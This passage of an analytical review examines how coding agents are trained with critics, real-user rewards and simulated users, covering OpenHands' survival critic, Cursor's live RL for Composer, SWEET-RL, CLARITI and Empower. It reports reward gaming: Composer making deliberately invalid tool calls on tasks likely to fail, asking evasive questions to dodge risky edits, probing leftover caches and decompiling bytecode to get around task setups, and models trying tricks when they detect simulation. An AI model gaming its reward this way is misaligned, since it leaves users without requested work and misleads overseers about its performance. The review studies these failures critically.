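Differences of one or two points in the table are not statistically significant. Wang and colleagues write that the agent's faults generally still go with lower success in real sessions, but four of the six faults with a significant difference there went with *higher* success: scope creep, risky actions, file-management errors and repeating a failed action. The differences are only 4 to 6 points. Perhaps developers keep more of the code from long, ambitious segments, which also give the agent more chances to make mistakes.

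No person verified o3's labels. o3 marked about 40% of the test segments as ignoring an instruction, which could mean that agents often ignore instructions or that o3 applies the label too readily.

### Training the critic

Wang and colleagues built the critic by adding outputs for the features and for success to Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a language model with 4 billion parameters. They trained it to predict o3's labels on every segment, and also to predict success on the few segments with an outcome. The training data also included 4,238 agent runs from SWE-Gym, a collection of programming tasks with unit tests.

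A segment ends before the user's reply, so the critic must predict from the agent's work whether the user will complain. In that respect it simulates a user, although it outputs only probabilities, not written feedback.

The critic takes at most 64,000 tokens of input and drops the beginning of anything longer, which is where the user states the request. At least a tenth of the real segments exceed this limit, so the critic may be judging the work in them without the user's request.

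It takes about one second per segment, compared with 17 seconds for o3, so developers can use it during a session.

### Predicting what developers keep

Wang and colleagues report the critics' accuracy as AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a critic scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

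The table shows results on segments that Wang and colleagues kept out of training. They tested each critic on the outcome it was trained on, either merging or survival, except the benchmark-trained critic, which they tested on both.

| Training | AUC for merging | AUC for survival |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark runs only | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Real outcomes, no features | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Real outcomes and features | 0.58 | 0.69 (strict), 0.54 (rounding), 0.51 (regression) |

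The critic trained only on benchmark runs did no better than chance on real outcomes. Random variation could easily produce a result of 0.48. A result of 0.45 is lower than chance would usually produce with 1,083 independent segments, but segments from the same conversation are not independent.

This doesn't show that benchmark training always fails on real sessions. The critic learned from only about 4,000 SWE-Gym runs, and it also did 12 points worse than random selection when choosing between attempts on SWE-bench. A critic trained on many more benchmark runs might rank real work better. But even a few thousand real outcomes help a great deal, since the critic trained without features reached 0.65 with the benchmark runs plus only 4,266 survival labels from real sessions.

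OpenHands' *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026) concludes that survival is a stronger training signal than merging because the strict survival critic scored 0.69 and the merge critic scored 0.58. But the two critics predict different outcomes, and survival may be easier to predict. Without the features, their scores are almost equal (0.65 and 0.64). The features improved the survival critic but made the merge critic worse, and Wang and colleagues' explanation, that survival gives credit to individual segments, doesn't account for that.

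Even the best critic approves too many segments when its scores are converted to yes-or-no predictions. It approves 87% of the successful segments, and 60% of its approvals are right, compared with about 54% if it approved everything. It therefore also approves roughly two thirds of the unsuccessful segments.

### Choosing among eight attempts

Wang and colleagues next used the critic to choose between agents' attempts at SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted all 500 tasks four times. The choice could affect the result on the 148 tasks where some attempts passed and others failed. The critic's choice passed on 73.8% of these tasks, compared with 57.9% for a random choice and 63.6% for a critic trained on survival without the features.

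On all 500 tasks the gain is smaller, from 73.2% to 77.8%, because on the other 352 tasks every choice gives the same result.

Some of the gain may also come from the critic telling the two models apart. If one model solved more of the 148 tasks, a critic could do well just by preferring that model's style. When the critic chose among four attempts by the same model, it beat a random choice by only 3.9 points for Sonnet and 2.6 for Opus, though the smaller gain could also be because it had four to choose from instead of eight. Comparing the critic with a rule that always picks an attempt by the stronger model would show how much preferring one model matters.

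The features made the critic more consistent across models. Without them, it beat random selection by 7.0 points on Sonnet's attempts but did 8.1 points worse than random on Opus's.

Developers can also save computing time by accepting the first attempt that scores above a threshold. Wang and colleagues report that a threshold of 0.5 gave a gain of 17.7 points over random selection after an average of 1.35 attempts. That gain is surprisingly high for a critic with an AUC of 0.62 on the benchmark. An average of 1.35 means the critic rejected at most 35% of first attempts, so it must have rejected mostly failures to gain that much.

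### Fine-tuning on selected sessions

Only one experiment used the critic to train a code-generating model. Wang and colleagues made three sets of 3,673 real segments each and fine-tuned Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct separately on each set. One set contained segments whose code had survived completely, one contained the segments the critic scored highest, and one was chosen at random. They tested the fine-tuned models on SWE-bench Verified.

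| Training data | Tasks solved out of 500 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 233 | 46.6% |
| Random segments | 231 | 46.2% |
| Segments chosen by the critic | 239 | 47.8% |
| Segments whose code survived completely | 252 | 50.4% |

The model fine-tuned on the critic's selection solved six more tasks than the base model and eight more than the model fine-tuned on randomly selected data. A gain of six tasks is too small to establish an improvement. Even if the new model had solved seven tasks that the base model missed and failed only one that the base model solved, a sign test would give p = 0.07. Fine-tuning usually causes many more gains and losses than that, so the actual p-value is probably higher.

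Selecting by actual survival gained 19 tasks, which is more promising. But the selected segments differ from the random ones in two ways: their code survived, and they led to a commit. Many of the random segments have no link to committed code and may be of little use for learning to fix bugs. A fairer control would have been a random choice among the segments with a survival label. More than two thirds of those had survived completely, so this control would have contained mostly the same segments and might have done nearly as well.

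SWE-bench also measures only whether the code passes tests. Wang and colleagues did not check whether developers keep more of the trained model's code, so the experiment provides little evidence about how faithfully the code follows developers' intent.

### What kept code reveals and what it misses

Still, a developer's decision to keep code contains information that a test lacks. The developer is solving a real problem, knows requirements that nobody wrote down, and may reject working code because it doesn't fit the rest of the project. Unlike the SPLASH workers, the developer knows first-hand what the code is for.

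Survival measures how much of the agent's code the developer keeps, so it doesn't account for code the agent failed to write. If the agent writes half a feature and the developer writes the rest, the agent's half can survive completely. This may be why an incomplete implementation made almost no difference to success in real sessions, although it lowered success on SWE-bench by 21 points.

Developers also keep code that they haven't read carefully. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions that developers had agreed to share. They measured survival earlier than Wang and colleagues did, as the share of an agent's code that reached a commit. It was 65.0% in "vibe coding" sessions, where the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code, and 55.9% when the developer wrote some of it too. Baumann and colleagues say the higher share may reflect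 better code or less scrutiny. But an automated scan found 3.8 times as many new security problems per committed line in vibe-coding sessions as in code that people wrote themselves, and 3.2 times as many as in code they wrote together with an agent.

If code survives because developers scrutinize it less, a critic trained on survival would learn to approve code that developers tend not to check. Wen and colleagues' reviewers approved wrong programs after inspecting them, whereas here the developer may not have inspected the code at all.

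Wang and colleagues also stop measuring at the merge, so a bug that appears a month later doesn't change the label. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) discusses a study by Xia and Miller that followed code in 182 projects for up to a year. Agents' lines were changed or removed at about the same rate as people's, but the rate of changes that fixed defects was 49% higher for agents' lines. If that is right, overall survival rates can hide a difference in quality even over a long period.

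Measuring for longer would bring its own problems. Rahman and colleagues analysed 854,139 merged lines and found that the results often depended on the method. When they treated lines as independent, code from Devin, an autonomous agent, was modified sooner than human code in 15 of 22 analyses across projects. When they allowed for lines in the same project changing together, this was true in only 3. They also found that Xia and Miller's result on defects depends on how fixes are identified. A critic trained on how long code survives after the merge would learn from labels that depend on the same choices.

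### Similar critics in reinforcement learning

Wang and colleagues propose using their critic as a reward for reinforcement learning but did not test it in that role, and as of October 2026 nobody else appears to have published such a test. They warn that relying on its score alone could lead to reward hacking. For instance, a policy could raise the predicted survival of its code by making very small changes.

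OpenHands also uses the critic while an agent works, a feature its documentation calls "highly experimental". When the score is low, the agent can be given a follow-up prompt to try again, which changes the work in that session but not the model.

*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) did use a similar critic as a reward, but trained it on unit-test results instead of developers' decisions. The paper found that a critic that is good at choosing among attempts isn't necessarily a good reward. Two early versions improved selection by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 points. Reinforcement learning with one of them steadily improved the policy, while training with the other became unstable and collapsed.

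The successful critic had an AUC 0.095 higher and was about three times better calibrated. A critic is well calibrated if, for example, 90% of the attempts it scores at 0.9 are correct. To choose the best attempt, a critic only has to rank a correct one first. In reinforcement learning, the policy learns from the scores of all its attempts, so errors further down the ranking also matter.

The final version of their critic has 30 billion parameters. For reinforcement learning, they added its score s, between 0 and 1, to a reward based on the tests:

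- 1 + s if the attempt passes
- s if it fails
- −0.5 + s if the agent doesn't finish

A passing attempt earns at least 1 and a failing one at most 1, so the critic's score cannot make a failure worth more than a success. The critic mainly helps the policy distinguish between attempts with the same test result. This reward led to a pass@1 of 54.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for tests alone. On SWE-bench Live, the critic alone did about as well as tests alone (20.4% and 20.0%), but a poorly calibrated critic reached only 12.0%.

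These results suggest caution about using the OpenHands critic as a reward. Shum and colleagues found that critics trained on fewer than 5,000 examples could choose worse attempts as the number of candidates grew, and Wang and colleagues had only 4,266 survival labels for training. The feature labels may make up for some of the shortage. But the OpenHands critic was built for real sessions, which usually have no tests to limit the effect of a bad score.

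*ExecuCritic* (2026) also depends on tests. It trains the critic alongside the code model and adds the critic's score to the training signal only to the extent that the critic agrees with the test results on the same group of programs. This protects the code model from a critic that is confidently wrong about correctness, but it could also suppress a justified objection to code that passes the tests but isn't what the user wanted.

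In *SWE-Critix*, Hu and Chong (2026) leave to future work the question of whether a critic could replace missing tests. Their model reads an agent's whole run, explains its judgement and predicts whether the tests will pass. It was right on 78% of the runs in their test set, compared with 66% for always predicting success. It recognised only 64% of the failures, so using its predictions as the reward would count more than a third of failed runs like these as successes.

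## Rewards taken directly from users of a coding product

Wang and colleagues trained a critic to predict whether a developer would keep an agent's code. A company with enough users can skip the prediction and base the reward on what those users do. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in coding agent, described in March 2026 how it trains its model, Composer, this way. The reward comes from real people instead of a simulator, but it is still a proxy for what users want.

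### Why Cursor trains on live use

Most of Composer's training is simulated. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the model works on coding tasks in close copies of real Cursor sessions, with the same tools. The rewards depend on whether the code is correct, concise and well engineered, with extra rewards for style and communication.

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that "it's much easier to simulate the computer than the person using it." A command gives much the same output on a copy of a developer's machine as on the original, but there is no such copy of the developer who reads that output. Jackson and colleagues call research on user simulators promising, though they say that a simulator unavoidably adds modelling error.

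In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, gives another reason for staying close to real use. He says a model can sometimes tell that it is in a simulated environment, and then tries tricks to get a better reward.

Live training can't replace simulated training, though. Cassano points out that people won't use a bad model, so it would get no feedback to learn from. Failed attempts in the product also drive users away, while failures in simulation only use up computing time.

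### The five-hour cycle

Each round of live training has five steps.

1. Cursor's software records how users respond to the current checkpoint (a saved version of the model) and collects billions of tokens of interactions.
2. Cursor converts the responses into rewards.
3. The training algorithm calculates how to change the model's weights and updates them.
4. The new checkpoint runs through regression tests, which check that it hasn't become worse. They include CursorBench, a private benchmark drawn from the sessions of Cursor's own engineers.
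5. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the checkpoint, and its users supply the data for the next round.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. Speed matters because the training algorithm needs reactions to the model it is updating, and once the weights change, the recorded reactions belong to an older model. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) explains this for Tab, Cursor's autocomplete model, which had a similar cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours. Jackson and colleagues add that training on older data makes it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

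Live feedback is also noisier. In simulation, Composer can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times. If 15 of 16 attempts succeed, the failure probably came from something the failed attempt did differently, and if all 16 fail, the task is probably too hard. A user's request gets only one attempt, so a bad reaction could have either cause. Cursor compensates by averaging over very large batches, and in the Sequoia Capital interview Cassano calls the method "pretty inefficient" for now.

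### What the A/B test measured

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, giving different versions to different users of Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency | −10.3% |

Cursor reported these results itself, and its post includes no sample sizes or confidence intervals. Cursor also didn't specify whether the changes are relative or in percentage points. If users had kept 60% of the edits before, a rise of 2.28% could mean 61.4% or 62.3%. The smaller rise would be statistically significant with roughly 10,000 independent edits in each group. A product of Cursor's size could easily collect that many, so chance may not be the main concern.

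A bigger problem is that the measures resemble the reward. Jackson and colleagues say that part of the reward comes from the edits the model makes, and Cassano says that the live training uses signs that a user was "happy or sad". If the rewards include kept edits and satisfied replies, the test shows that training raised what it rewarded, but not whether users ended up with better software. Kept edits also have the same weaknesses as the code-survival labels in Wang and colleagues' data. The faster responses might account for some of the drop in complaints.

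### Broken tool calls

Composer reads files and runs commands by making tool calls, which are structured requests to the surrounding software. At first, Cursor discarded every training example that contained an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples never received a negative reward.

Suppose a success gets a reward of 1, a failure gets −1, and Composer has a 30% chance of completing a task. A proper attempt then gets −0.4 on average, while a broken call gets no reward or penalty. The examples with broken calls were discarded before they reached the training algorithm, so they can't have reinforced broken calls directly. But every penalised failure makes proper attempts at such tasks less likely, and since the probabilities add up to one, other outputs become more likely, including broken calls.

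Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples. The size of the penalty, which the post doesn't give, would also matter. With a penalty of −1, a broken call is never better than trying the task, but at −0.2 it would still be better than trying on any task with less than a 40% chance of success.

### Questions in place of risky edits

In the second case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because part of the reward depended on its edits and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. But because of what Jackson and colleagues call a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to avoid edits never reversed, and the share of responses with edits would have kept falling steeply.

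Cursor hasn't published the formula, but Jain gives a simplified reward for Tab that shows how such an incentive can arise. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. This suits autocomplete, because a user who sees no suggestion keeps typing. The Tab model trained with a more complicated version of this reward made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so the model mostly dropped unwanted ones.

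When a coding agent asks a question instead of making an edit, the user still needs the change they requested. In a hypothetical set of 100 requests, 80 are easy and 20 are risky, and users keep 90% of the easy edits and 40% of the risky ones. If Composer edits every time, users keep 80 of 100 edits. If it asks a question on every risky request instead, they keep 72 of 80, which raises the share of edits kept from 80% to 90% but leaves eight fewer users with a change they wanted. The published A/B figure could hide a shift of this kind, because the post doesn't report how often each version made an edit.

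Cursor changed the reward function to stop the decline, but doesn't describe the change. One simple fix would be to penalise each question. Under the Tab formula, a penalty of 0.1 would lower the threshold for editing from 25% to 15%, and a penalty of 0.25 would make the model edit however low its chance of success. A fixed penalty is also a crude way to train an assistant to ask, because it discourages necessary questions as much as evasive ones.

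### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training gives a model more opportunities for reward hacking, because it can exploit any part of the system that collects data and calculates rewards. But they argue that hacking is also harder to get away with. In simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, and nothing outside the benchmark shows that the score is wrong. Real users have work to finish and are less forgiving, so every attempted hack effectively becomes a bug report. They write that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model.

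The argument depends mostly on that "if", and in both of Cursor's cases the reward had failed to capture what users want. The post doesn't credit users with exposing the second case, the evasive questions, which Cursor caught through monitoring. It doesn't say how the broken tool calls were discovered. A user who gets a reasonable-sounding question can't know that an earlier checkpoint would have made the edit. The change was visible only in the editing rate across many sessions.

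Monitoring can catch cheating in simulation too. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes training tasks in which an agent removes a feature from a codebase and the model has to rebuild it. In one task, the model found a leftover type-checker cache and worked out its format to recover a deleted function signature. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party interface. Cursor discovered these workarounds with monitoring agents, without user complaints.

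User feedback helps with failures that people notice soon, such as code that won't run or a change to the wrong file. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. But a missing permission check could go unnoticed for months, and the edit counts as kept until someone finds the problem. If a user found it after 30 days, Cursor could have released 144 checkpoints by then, and the model would have been rewarded for the edit near the start of that period.

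Some users will never notice flaws in the code. If developers keep more code when they check it less, as may have happened in Baumann and colleagues' vibe-coding sessions, rewards based on what they keep would favour flawed code. Adding more users who overlook the same flaws wouldn't help.

Live data also leaves out people who stop using the product. Cassano's reason for simulated training is that people who avoid a bad model give no feedback, and the same applies to people who abandon Composer after a poor experience. They may complain in their last session, but later checkpoints are trained only on feedback from users who stayed.

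Feedback may come later as agents take on longer tasks. Jackson and colleagues expect users to return every few hours or less often, which would make feedback less frequent. They also expect it to be clearer, because users will be judging a finished result. The delay gives some failures time to show up, but users will have more code to check at once.

### Written hints in Composer 2.5

It is hard to tell from a single reward which step went wrong in a session with hundreds of tool calls. For Composer 2.5, Cursor added "targeted textual feedback", which corrects the model at the point of the mistake. In its announcement, Cursor presents this feedback as part of the model's main reinforcement-learning run and doesn't mention the live updates.

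If Composer calls a tool that isn't available, gets the error "Tool not found", and then completes the task anyway, the error hardly affects the final reward. Cursor therefore inserts a hint into the context at the message with the bad call, such as a reminder of the available tools. The model with the hint is the teacher, and the same model without it is the student. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's for that turn only, while the usual reward still applies to the whole session.

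The loss for that turn is the KL divergence between the two, which here pulls the policy towards the hinted version of itself instead of holding it near its starting model. If the student gives the missing tool a probability of 0.6 and a valid one 0.4, and the teacher gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence from student to teacher is

0.6 ln(0.6/0.1) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.9) = 0.75

Once the student has moved to 0.2 and 0.8, the divergence is only 0.04. The student never sees the hint, so it learns to choose the valid tool without one. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) describes the same idea as a way to "compile away" the need for feedback.

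Cursor doesn't say who or what writes the hints. Its announcement says only that "we construct a short hint", which could mean a person, a fixed template or another model. In AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), a conference talk, Lee Robinson of Cursor says the teacher can be a different model or the same one, but he doesn't identify the hint writer either. A template would be enough for the tool reminder, since the software already has a list of available tools. But Cursor also used hints to improve coding style and communication, and a person or model would have to read a confusing explanation to write a useful hint about it.

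Users may influence the hints indirectly. Robinson says that Cursor sorts users' ratings and comments to find weaknesses that later versions should address, but he doesn't say whether the hints target those weaknesses.

Cursor hasn't published a comparison of Composer 2.5 with and without the hints. The best evidence for the general approach is Kara and Ersoy's *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (2026), in which a frozen critic model writes the feedback. Feedback matched to the steps of the model's reasoning beat GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method that compares several attempts at a task, by 16.11 points, and beat showing the teacher a reference solution by 5.27 points. A reference solution usually differs from the model's own attempt in wording and approach, so it pushes the model to change even the steps it got right, while step-by-step feedback mainly changes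 the steps that failed.

These results depend on useful feedback, and Cursor doesn't describe how it checks its hints. Unlike ILF, which filtered its rewrites with unit tests, Cursor's method trains directly on the probabilities that the hint produces. If a hint is wrong, the model could learn the mistake, and only the reward for the whole session would counteract it.

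## Coding assistants trained with a simulated collaborator

Composer learned to ask questions to avoid risky edits. Other researchers deliberately train assistants to ask questions, using a language model to play the user. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ColBench, a benchmark of such conversations, and a method for training on it.

### The two ColBench tasks

In the backend task, the assistant writes a Python function of up to 50 lines. The assistant receives a short description and the function's name and inputs, but not details such as how to treat unusual cases. The user simulator, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, has a reference function and uses it to answer questions briefly, but doesn't write any code. The assistant must submit its function within ten exchanges, and gets a reward of 1 if the function passes ten hidden unit tests and 0 otherwise.

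In the frontend task, the assistant designs a web page from a general description that leaves out the layout and colours. It shows a draft in each round but can't ask questions in words. Qwen2-VL-72B, a model that reads images and text, compares the draft with a reference page and describes the differences. For the final score, the CLIP model turns images of both pages into vectors, and the reward is their cosine similarity.

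Llama-3.1-70B, which simulated the human collaborator, also wrote the backend functions, descriptions and tests, using excerpts from the web as inspiration. Zhou and colleagues kept a function only if it passed its tests, and they inspected the 1,000 tasks in the test set by hand.

### How the critic credits single turns

A single reward at the end of a conversation doesn't show which question helped, so SWEET-RL trains a critic to score each turn. The critic has access to the reference solution, but the assistant does not. If the reference function has a special case for empty lists, the critic can score a question about empty lists as useful before the conversation ends.

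For the backend task, the training data are 15,000 recorded conversations between the simulator and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Zhou and colleagues pair conversations about the same task in which one earned a higher reward than the other. The critic is also a language model, and its score for a turn is

A = average over the turn's tokens of ln(p_critic / p_start)

Here p_critic is the probability that the critic gives a token, and p_start is the probability from the same model before training. Both models see the conversation so far and the reference solution. If training has doubled the probability of every token in a turn, the turn scores ln 2 = 0.69. Adding up the turn scores gives a total S for each conversation, and the loss is

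loss = −ln σ(β(S_better − S_worse))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and β is a constant. With β = 1, the loss is 0.69 if the totals are equal and 0.13 if the better conversation is ahead by 2.

The individual turns have no labels, and the loss on a single pair is the same however the credit is divided among them. The critic therefore has to learn the division from thousands of pairs, which is presumably possible because questions about something in the reference code occur more often in successful conversations.

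The critic's rankings are then used to train the assistant. At each turn of a conversation, the assistant writes 16 possible replies and the critic ranks them. One reply from the top half and one from the bottom half form a pair, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the first more likely relative to the second. This stage needs no new answers from the simulator, so a developer could apply the method to recorded conversations with real people, but only if each conversation had a reference solution and a score.

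### Results with simulated users

The table compares versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GPT-4o. Rejection fine-tuning is supervised fine-tuning on successful conversations, and multi-turn DPO trains on pairs of whole conversations without a critic.

| Model | Backend: function passes all tests | Frontend: page closer to the reference than GPT-4o's |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, no conversation | 6.9% | 13.6% |
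| Llama, untrained | 22.4% | 33.8% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 28.2% | 38.6% |
| Llama, multi-turn DPO | 34.4% | 42.8% |
| Llama, SWEET-RL | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| GPT-4o | 40.4% | 50.0% |

SWEET-RL solved 60 more of the 1,000 backend tasks than multi-turn DPO, a gap that the choice of test tasks would not easily explain. Its advantage on the frontend was 27 of 500 pages, which could be due to chance.

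The method depends on the reference solution. When the critic had no access to it, backend success fell to 31.2%, below multi-turn DPO. Without averaging over tokens, the assistant's replies became shorter and shorter, and success fell to 3.6%.

*InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assigns credit to individual turns without using a reference solution. ColBench is one of its benchmarks. The method measures how much the user's answer changes the assistant's next action. The assistant's model calculates the probability of that action twice, once with the real answer and once with "No information found" in its place. If the real answer raises the probability of every token from 0.5 to 0.8, the turn receives a reward of ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47. A turn also receives credit when the answer sends the assistant in the wrong direction, so Kong and colleagues combine this reward with the result of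 the task. The information reward has the most weight when all attempts at a task have similar results, because the model can then learn little from the results.

### Where the intent comes from

ColBench's reference solution fixes the user's intent in advance, as the gold query did for Yan and colleagues' simulator, so the simulated user's goals and priorities can't change after it sees a draft. If the assistant designs a page that a person would like better than the reference, the assistant's score goes down. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that real collaborators may have only a general idea of what they want, but consider a fixed reference a reasonable assumption because it makes the simulation more reliable.

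The reference code also determines details that a user may not care about, such as whether a function returns 0 or nothing for an empty list. If asked, a real user might say "whatever is normal", while the simulator can look up an answer in the code. The hidden tests may check that detail, and the backend reward doesn't penalise extra questions, so training can encourage the assistant to ask about details that a person would rather leave to it.

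Simulators can be less rigid. The simulated user in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) may occasionally "realize a different need", though the tasks are airline and retail customer service, not coding. But a model writes the new need, so it isn't evidence of what a person would want.

A simulator given the whole answer may also reveal too much. In *UserProxyBench* (2026), which includes telecom and banking tasks, an agent asked 0.26 fewer questions per successful task when simulated users volunteered information, and earned the same reward. An assistant trained with such users could learn to rely on information that real people give only when asked.

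All of Zhou and colleagues' results come from simulated collaborators, so they don't show whether people would get better code from the trained assistant. Their simulators are general-purpose models given instructions, not trained on human conversations. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), only training with a sufficiently human-like simulator consistently matched or beat training on single replies in real conversations.

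### Learning to ask about bug reports

*Asking What Matters* trains CLARITI, a version of Qwen3 8B, to ask questions about real bug reports and feature requests. CLARITI sees a report with some information removed and writes one set of questions before a separate coding agent starts work. GPT-5 plays the user and answers from the full report. Training changes only CLARITI, not the coding agent.

Running the coding agent for every set of questions would have made training too expensive, so the reward doesn't depend on whether the bug gets fixed. It is the average of four scores from a model judge:

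- the share of questions that the shortened report doesn't already answer
- the share that aren't generic or repetitive
- the share whose answers appear in the full report
- the average relevance of the questions, which depends on how well each kind of information predicted a successful fix in an earlier experiment

The agent succeeded on 22.4% of 250 shortened reports without questions, 35.6% with GPT-5's questions and 36.8% with CLARITI's. With the full reports, it succeeded on 41.6%. CLARITI's questions led to success on only three more reports than GPT-5's, but CLARITI asked an average of 3.0 questions, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5.

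The third score treats the full report as everything the user knows. Suppose CLARITI asks whether the user would prefer an empty result or an error message. The user could easily answer, but if the report doesn't mention this preference, the question counts as unanswerable and training discourages it. The researchers acknowledge that real users may know more or less than the report contains.

The relevance score also gives more weight to questions about symptoms than to questions about intent. Error information has a weight of 0.340 and expected behaviour 0.105, although the experiment behind these weights was too small to rank the categories reliably. After training, 26.4% of CLARITI's questions were about the error and 16.7% were about the expected behaviour. For GPT-5, the figures were 10.2% and 21.5%. In Kim and colleagues' tests, however, adding the desired behaviour to bug reports clearly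 helped.

GPT-5 also played the user in the final test, so the gain still needs confirmation with real people. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) confirmed such a gain with 76 people, who came closer to a target picture while answering fewer questions. However, the assistant in that study wrote prompts for an image generator, not code.

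### Completing only what is predictable

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) presents Empower, a method for training an autocomplete assistant that doesn't ask questions, because they interrupt the programmer. The assistant learns to write only what is predictable from the text so far and then stop, which leaves the next choice to the programmer. Empower is named after empowerment, a measure of how much a person's actions influence what happens later. If almost anyone would type the same next few characters, typing them has little influence, so the assistant can do it instead.

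Training takes four steps and doesn't need a simulated user or a reward.

1. The developer takes a program and cuts it off at a random point.
2. A language model that sees only the text before the cut, and not the problem the program solves, calculates the probability of the text that actually followed.
3. The algorithm finds the longest continuation for which −log₂ of that probability is below a threshold η.
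4. The developer fine-tunes the assistant to write that continuation and stop.

With η = 0.32, the whole continuation must have a probability above 0.80. If its first three tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.95, their product is 0.92, so the assistant learns to write those three tokens. If the next token has a probability of 0.5, the product drops to 0.46, so the training example ends before that token.

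Predictability is only a rough guide to which choices matter. A variable's name may be hard to predict but not affect the result, and a predictable continuation may be wrong for a particular user. For example, an assistant might well average the films' daily prices when the analyst wanted the other calculation. She could reject the suggestion only if she noticed the difference.

### Gemma as the programmer

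Ellis and colleagues first tested Empower with Gemma-3-27B as the programmer, on 554 competitive-programming problems from LiveCodeBench. In each round, the assistant suggested code, Gemma accepted or rejected it, and Gemma then added up to ten tokens. The assistant was trained on Gemma's attempts at 4,138 other problems, so it learned what was predictable in the code of the model it would later help.

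With an assistant based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, pass@1 was 17.6% after Empower training, 6.4% without training, and 7.0% after training to write the next 20 tokens. Two other assistant models gave similar results. The gain varied more with Llama-3.3-70B as the programmer. One Empower assistant reached 21.8%, while its untrained version, limited to suggestions of at most ten tokens, reached 19.8%.

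Two features of the test favour cautious suggestions. Gemma can't change code it has already accepted, so one bad suggestion can ruin a program that a person would correct. Its instructions also forbid it to reject a suggestion for being "minor" or "short". The published tables don't show how many problems Gemma solves without an assistant, so the test shows that Empower was better than other assistants but not whether it was better than no assistant.

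### Eighteen human programmers

In the double-blind study, 18 people each worked on one of two Python problems, first for up to 25 minutes without help, then for up to 15 minutes with each of two assistants in random order. One assistant was Llama trained with Empower, and the other was Llama without that training, with suggestions limited to 20 tokens.

Fourteen of the 18 participants (78%) said they would enjoy using the Empower assistant more. The reported p-value of 0.015 is for a one-sided test, and a two-sided test gives 0.03. Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, which could easily be due to chance.

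| | Simulated test | Human study |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold η for Empower | 0.32 | 4 |
| Limit on the untrained assistant's suggestions | 10 tokens | 20 tokens |
| Suggestions accepted, Empower | 67.0% | 8.1% |
| Suggestions accepted, untrained assistant | 64.9% | 6.2% |
| Problems solved, Empower | 17.6% | not reported |
| Problems solved, untrained assistant | 6.4% | not reported |

People preferred the Empower assistant and accepted a larger share of its suggestions, but the human study doesn't confirm the main simulated result, that programmers solve more problems with it. The human study also used a different version of Empower, with η = 4 instead of the simulation's 0.32. Ellis and colleagues chose η = 4 after a pilot study with people. At η = 4, a continuation needs a probability of only 1/16, so it can include three choices as uncertain as a coin toss, while η = 0.32 doesn't allow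 even one.

People accepted a higher share of the Empower assistant's suggestions but fewer in total, about 17 of 208 per person compared with about 21 of 333 for the other assistant. They deleted fewer characters per accepted suggestion with Empower (9.6 against 12.9), but its suggestions were also about half as long. If the accepted suggestions were of average length for each assistant, people deleted 22% of the accepted text from Empower and 16% from the other assistant.

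Participants had also worked on the problem alone before they tried either assistant, so many probably knew what they wanted to write. That favors an assistant that finishes predictable code and leaves the decisions to them. Someone starting on an unfamiliar problem might prefer an assistant that makes longer suggestions or asks questions.

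## User simulators trained on human conversations

In ColBench and the CLARITI experiments, the simulated user was a general-purpose model instructed to act like a person. These models are trained to be helpful assistants, and they remain helpful when they play the user. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) report that one GPT-5.5 agent completed 63.6% of the customer-service tasks in τ-bench with real users, but 82% to 84% when three leading models played the user. An agent that practises with these models gets easier conversations than it will have with real users. Several groups therefore train the simulator on messages that people sent to assistants. Most of their experiments contain no programming tasks, so the results are evidence about the method but not yet about its use for code.

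### Predicting the next message

The simplest training target is whatever the real person wrote next. UserLM, a simulator introduced in *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), reverses the usual roles, so that the model learns to write the user's messages instead of the assistant's. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, give the loss for this kind of training as

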